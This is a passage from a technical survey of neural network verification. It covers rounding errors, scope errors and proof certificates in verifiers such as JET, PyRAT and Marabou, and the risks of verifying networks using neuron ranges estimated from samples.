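JET and the CPU version of PyRAT use outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the two-decimal example, the bias of −0.999 becomes a range from −1.00 to −0.99. The upper bound on the pre-activation is then $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, so the neuron stays unstable and the solver can still find the counterexample. The computed range is slightly too wide, which may slow verification but cannot produce a false proof.

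Rounding outwards can slow a verifier considerably. PyRAT's CPU version finished only one of the nine queries, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to how often it has to switch the processor's rounding mode. PyRAT's GPU version relies on PyTorch, which offers no control over rounding. JET rounds outwards on GPUs, but it solved only two of the three small queries and none of the six larger ones. Neither result isolates the effect of rounding, because the tools also differ in hardware or search method.

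With outward rounding, a verifier's results hold for the deployed program only if the analysis also accounts for that program's numerical errors. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend reporting which implementations a verifier's results apply to. A network that uses only integers avoids the problem if the verifier models the same integer operations.

A simpler precaution is to leave a safety margin $\delta$ around zero. The analysis then marks a neuron as inactive only if its upper bound is at most $-\delta$, and as active only if its lower bound is at least $\delta$. This takes almost no computation, but neurons with bounds inside the margin are still treated as unstable.

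The margin has to be larger than the possible error. For a weighted sum of $n$ terms, counting the bias as one, a standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error to

$$\frac{n\epsilon}{1 - n\epsilon}\Big(|b| + \sum_j |w_j h_j|\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is $2^{-24}$ in single precision and $2^{-53}$ in double precision. If a sum has 785 terms whose sizes add up to 100, the limit is about 0.005 in single precision and 0.000000000009 in double precision. Errors from earlier layers come on top of this.

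A small fixed margin is not safe for every network. If a program computes $2^{54} + 1 - 2^{54} - 0.5$ from left to right, it gets −0.5, though the correct answer is 0.5. A margin of one millionth would not prevent the false conclusion that the neuron is inactive. The formula gives a limit of about 16 here, which is large enough to prevent this error.

### Wrong scope, and certificates that record it

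An error of scope occurs when the solver applies a true fact to cases that its proof does not cover. More accurate arithmetic cannot prevent this. In the two-neuron network from *Clip-and-Verify*, the second neuron is inactive in the branch where the first is inactive. If the solver kept treating the second neuron as inactive after leaving that branch, the output would reduce to $\text{ReLU}(z_1)$, which is never negative. The solver would then report that the property holds and miss the counterexample at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$.

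A proof certificate can help with rounding and scope errors because it records which constraints a bound depends on and how they imply it. The complete clipping calculation already provides a certificate for this network. Adding five times the branch's assumption, $x_1 - 7x_2 \leq -6$, to 34 times the input limit, $x_2 \leq 1$, gives $5x_1 - x_2 \leq 4$, so the second neuron's pre-activation is at most −3.

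A separate program, the checker, can confirm this with a few exact multiplications and additions, without repeating the search. The certificate includes the branch's assumption, so if the solver uses the bound outside that branch, the checker can reject the bound, as long as it compares the certificate with the constraints that apply there.

In general, if the constraints are $Av \leq b$, a certificate for the bound $g^\top v \leq \beta$ is a list of non-negative multipliers $\lambda$ such that

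$$\lambda^\top A = g^\top \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda^\top b \leq \beta.$$

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions, so nobody has to trust the solver that found them. The same method can show that a branch is impossible. If the branch in the example also assumed that the second neuron was active, adding $-5x_1 + x_2 \leq -7$ to $5x_1 - x_2 \leq 4$ would give $0 \leq -3$, a contradiction.

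The solver can find the multipliers with ordinary rounded arithmetic. Suppose it returns a multiplier of 4.999 instead of 5. The sum then falls short of $5x_1 - x_2$ by $0.001x_1 - 0.007x_2$, which is at most 0.016 in the input region. Including this remainder gives a bound of −2.978 instead of −3, and the proof that the neuron is inactive is still exact. This takes far less work than solving the whole MILP in exact arithmetic, which Jia and Rinard expected to be too slow.

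*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a verifier designed around such certificates. Whenever the verifier proves a neuron stable, it stores a certificate before replacing the ReLU with a linear equation. It can also combine bounds from two branches, keeping the looser one for their combined region. Other branches can reuse a fact only if it holds over the whole input domain.

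A fact in this design may still be false outside the scope in which it was proved. The constraints at each step include the negated property, so a certificate of stability may be valid only for that query. Gokavarapu also states that a bound combined from two branches can be "reused globally", but the proof covers only the region that those two branches make up. If that region is part of a larger domain, the bound may be false elsewhere. An implementation would have to ensure that a reused fact holds over the whole domain.

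### The cost of certificates

Checking one certificate takes a single pass through the nonzero coefficients of the constraints it uses, but a full proof may contain many certificates. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes proofs as trees that copy the solver's search, with a list of multipliers at the end of every branch. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and therefore the proof size, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. On one ACAS Xu query, Reluplex made 548,496 splits, so a proof of this kind would need 548,497 lists of multipliers.

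Gokavarapu's paper outlines experiments for the new design but reports no running times, so the design's overhead is still unknown. Facts that reduce the number of splits should also shorten the proof, though each fact then needs its own certificate.

The checker must also be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifiers are usually too complex to prove correct, but a checker can be small enough. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), the later checker, written in Imandra, was the first for neural network verification to be proved correct. Even if the checker is correct, a proof about the network in exact arithmetic does not cover rounding in the deployed program.

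### Neurons that stay inactive on every sample

The range of values seen in a sample always lies inside the true range. Any error from sampling is therefore dangerous, because it makes neurons look more stable than they are.

The risk grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and its pre-activation is their sum minus 9. It is active on only 1/3,628,800 of the input region. A set of 350,000 random samples would miss that part entirely about 91% of the time.

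Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use sampled ranges to speed up verification and attach a confidence level to the result. Their weaker guarantee covers only a fraction $R$ of the input region. To have confidence $\psi$ that a sampled upper bound holds for at least that fraction, the number of samples must satisfy

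$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1 - \psi)}{\ln R}.$$

For 99% confidence and 99.9% of the region, $n$ is 4,603 samples. The paper applies this formula to both ends of the range at once, which strictly requires about 6,600. In the one-neuron example, the neuron is inactive on 99.9% of the region, so this guarantee could be correct even if every counterexample lies in the remaining 0.1%.

Their stronger guarantee is meant to cover the whole region. It widens each range by an amount that depends on the gaps between the most extreme samples. If $Y_n$ and $Y_{n-1}$ are the two largest values, the new upper bound is

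$$Y_n + \frac{Y_n - Y_{n-1}}{(1-p)^{-a} - 1},$$

where $p$ is the permitted probability of error and $a$ is an estimate, based on other large values in the sample, of how the distribution behaves near its maximum. This works only if the distribution has a suitable shape. Suppose that the ten-input neuron feeds another neuron, which subtracts 0.5 from its output. If every sample misses the active part, every sampled value of the second neuron's pre-activation is −0.5. The gap is zero, so the formula adds nothing, and the second neuron appears to be inactive. Its true maximum is 0.5.

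Marzari and colleagues suggest restoring the required shape by splitting every ReLU, but the main reason to look for stable neurons is to avoid splits. A widened range can also be too narrow. In their small example with 10,000 samples, the widened upper bound on the network's output was 18.83, while the true maximum was 18.89. They therefore use sampling only for the hidden neurons and compute the output bound with CROWN, whose looseness can absorb small errors.

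The stated confidence of at least 99% applies to one set of ranges for the whole network. The search draws new samples for every branch, so the chances of error can add up. If each set has up to a 1% chance of being wrong, adding these chances over 100 branches gives an upper bound of 100% on the chance of any error, which guarantees nothing.

Computing ranges from 350,000 samples took 0.001 to 0.004 seconds per set on a graphics processor. With the sampled ranges, α,β-CROWN answered "safe" to all eight queries that the ordinary version had left open on two image benchmarks. Because the ordinary version had not settled these queries, the experiment cannot show whether the answers are right. On one of the benchmarks, total time fell from 1,430 seconds to 426, but the six queries left open there would account for 1,200 of the original seconds if each ran to its 200-second limit.

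Samples can still help a verifier whose results must be certain. If a neuron is clearly active on one sample and clearly inactive on another, it is unstable, and the analysis can skip trying to prove it stable. A neuron that has the same state on every sample is a good candidate for a stability proof, but the solver should keep both cases until that proof exists.
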